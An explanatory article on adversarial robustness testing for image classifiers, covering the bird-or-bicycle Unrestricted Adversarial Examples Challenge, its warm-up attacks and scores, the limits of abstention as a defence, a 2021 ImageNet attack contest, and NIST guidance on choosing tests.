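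Every few weeks, a review board would choose promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the total prize money, and the other half would go to attackers. The long wait was meant to give attackers time to study a defence and design an attack for it.

### The warm-up

Before the contest, the organisers opened a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first was the grid search over rotations and shifts. The second, SPSA, makes L-infinity changes and estimates the gradient from how the model's scores respond to small random changes. The third, the Boundary attack, makes L2 changes and uses only the model's final answers. It starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers to get closer to the original.

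The table gives the scores from the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. They are accuracies at 80% coverage, so each model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

| Model | Task | Unaltered | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity (SPSA) | L2 (Boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Two-class MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained network | Two-class MNIST | 100% | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
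| ResNet trained on extra contest pictures | Bird or bicycle | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | Bird or bicycle | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | Bird or bicycle | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | Bird or bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The undefended ResNet trained on ImageNet kept 92.2% accuracy under the grid search, while the ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues kept only 31% under a similar attack. Much of the difference probably comes from the ResNet's easier task of telling birds from bicycles, since a tilted bird may look like another species but hardly like a bicycle. Training data seems to matter too, because the other undefended ResNet kept only 49.5%. Yet both ResNets had less than 3% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, so having just two very different classes did not protect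 them from noise.

The MNIST figure of 19.6% is less certain, because an earlier copy of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* page lists it for the ordinary network and lists 0% for the adversarially trained one.

### Why beating fixed attacks proves little

Brown and colleagues expected some entries to beat the warm-up attacks without solving the problem, and built one to demonstrate this. Their program adds random noise to the image, runs an ordinary classifier, and reports a score of exactly 1 for the leading class and 0 for the other. This completely stops both pixel attacks, Boundary and SPSA. The Boundary attack can't follow the decision boundary because the noise keeps moving it slightly, and SPSA gets no useful gradient because the scores no longer change gradually.

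The adversarial images still exist, and an attacker who knew about the defence could average many outputs to recover the missing information. The defence does not work against the grid search, which tries every setting.

Qin and Uesato's entry may be much better than this, since its name, "LLR_ADV_TRAIN", suggests adversarial training. But they knew which three attacks it would face, and we can't infer from a perfect score against those attacks how the model would label a bicycle with feathers painted on its frame. The full contest would have let attackers try such pictures.

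In April 2020, the project page announced that the organisers were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a copy of the page at Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. Brown and colleagues' code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a listing updated in December 2025. The full contest probably never ran, as there appears to be no public record of it, such as a list of competing defences, a set of submitted attacks or a prize winner.

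### Could a model win by abstaining?

The rules let a model use any method to abstain on every adversarial picture. A model could therefore win without being very useful, by answering only for typical photographs and abstaining whenever a bird was tilted or oddly lit.

Such a model would still be hard to build. It has to accept most ordinary photographs that it has never seen. Memorising the qualifying pictures and rejecting all others wouldn't work, because those pictures are private and the organisers reserved the right to run further tests. An attacker can add invisible noise to a photograph that the model accepts, and the model must then either detect the noise or classify the photograph correctly anyway.

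NIST cites research showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a classifier that withstands them. To see why, suppose that a model always answers correctly on ordinary pictures, and that within a distance ε of them it either answers correctly or abstains. Someone could use it to classify an attacked picture that lies within ε/2 of an ordinary one:

1. Search all pictures within ε/2 of the attacked picture for one on which the model does not abstain.
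2. Return the model's answer on that picture.

A search for a picture that the model accepts within ε/2 of the altered one must succeed, because the original is such a picture. Any picture the search finds is at most ε from the original, so the model's answer is correct. Reliable abstention under changes of up to ε therefore makes it possible to classify every picture correctly under changes of up to ε/2, although the search could take impractically long.

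Changes such as a 30-degree tilt may be easier to detect, especially if they leave black corners. Whether abstaining is acceptable then depends on what happens to the rejected pictures. The phishing detector that NIST describes passes uncertain cases to security analysts. If a photo-sharing site received a million pictures a day and its model abstained on 20%, people would have to check 200,000. In a self-driving car, there may be no time for a person to check. A test that allows abstention should therefore also measure how often a model abstains on harmless but unusual pictures.

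### What benchmarks and official guidance ask for

A 2021 contest went less far. Liu, Zhang and Zhang won it with an attack that kept its pixel changes as small as possible. The organisers, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), report in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that they received 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams. The winners counted 1,559 teams, so most presumably never submitted anything.

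In the early rounds, a program scored each team by multiplying three numbers: the share of pictures that fooled the target models, a measure of how natural the pictures looked as a group, and a measure of how close each one was to its original. The organisers added the closeness measure to stop teams from submitting photographs found online. It rules out one of the simplest unrestricted attacks and gives higher scores to small changes.

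In the final round, five people voted on whether each picture still showed the same thing, and five rated its quality on a five-point scale. Pictures whose meaning had changed scored zero. The second-placed team had fooled the target models on only 46% of pictures in the first round, but its pictures looked good. The winners' successful pictures averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality. The targets were ordinary networks protected only by simple steps such as blurring, so the results provide little evidence about stronger defences.

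The table compares this contest with three other tests.

| Test | What the attacker may submit | Who checks the label | How far the attacker can adapt to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | A test picture changed within a norm budget | Nobody, because the budget is assumed to preserve it | AutoAttack uses the model's gradients but the same settings for every defence |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | A test picture altered by one of eight attacks not used in training | People, in a separate study | The attacks use the model's gradients |
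| Chen and colleagues | A changed version of a given photograph | Five people for each picture in the final round | Teams had little information about the target models |
| Brown and colleagues | Any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle | At least three people, who must all agree | Attackers would have had the complete model and 90 days |

NIST's taxonomy does not prescribe a test of this kind, but it recommends testing defences against strong adaptive attacks. It describes black-box attacks as the most practical, but recommends white-box tests for assessing a system's worst-case performance.

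The taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences. Researchers have developed these mainly for small pixel changes, but the real attackers it describes used masks, wigs, cropping and blurring. A company that relied on this advice alone might protect its system against the wrong attacks.

### Choosing attacks for security, reliability and research

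For security, developers should first consider who wants to defeat the system. Carlini (2021), in *Attacks that matter*, recommends studying real systems, such as content filters, under realistic threat models. A test of the copyright filter should include cropped, bordered and re-filmed videos, and an attack should count as successful only if people could still enjoy the match. Gilmer and colleagues advise testing simple random changes first, because attackers without expertise will try those and a model that fails on them will also fail against a more careful search.

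The test should also count how many tries an attack takes, since a website can ban an account after the first few. It should include norm-bounded noise if attackers can compute it, because the noise leaves the match just as watchable. Developers should test the whole system as well as the classifier. For example, a phone that unlocks by face recognition may also measure the face's depth, which makes it harder to fool with a photograph.

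Reliability concerns changes that happen without an attacker, so a test should include each change about as often as it occurs in practice. For a phone camera, this means measuring how far people tilt their phones and testing those angles, along with small shifts, blur and image compression. Average accuracy is usually the right measure. Searching a grid of angles for the worst one would overstate the everyday error rate, but it is useful when one error could be disastrous and the system will see each object from many angles, as a self-driving car does.

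For research into why classifiers fail, a norm budget is still the most practical choice, because the results are comparable and sometimes provable. Researchers should run AutoAttack and an attack designed for the defence, with a budget small enough that people would still give the image its original label. If they claim broader robustness, they should also test the defence on kinds of change it wasn't trained on, as Gilmer and colleagues recommended and Kaufmann and colleagues later did. To support a claim that a model never makes a confident mistake, they would need an open contest with human judges, like the one planned for classifiers that tell birds from bicycles.
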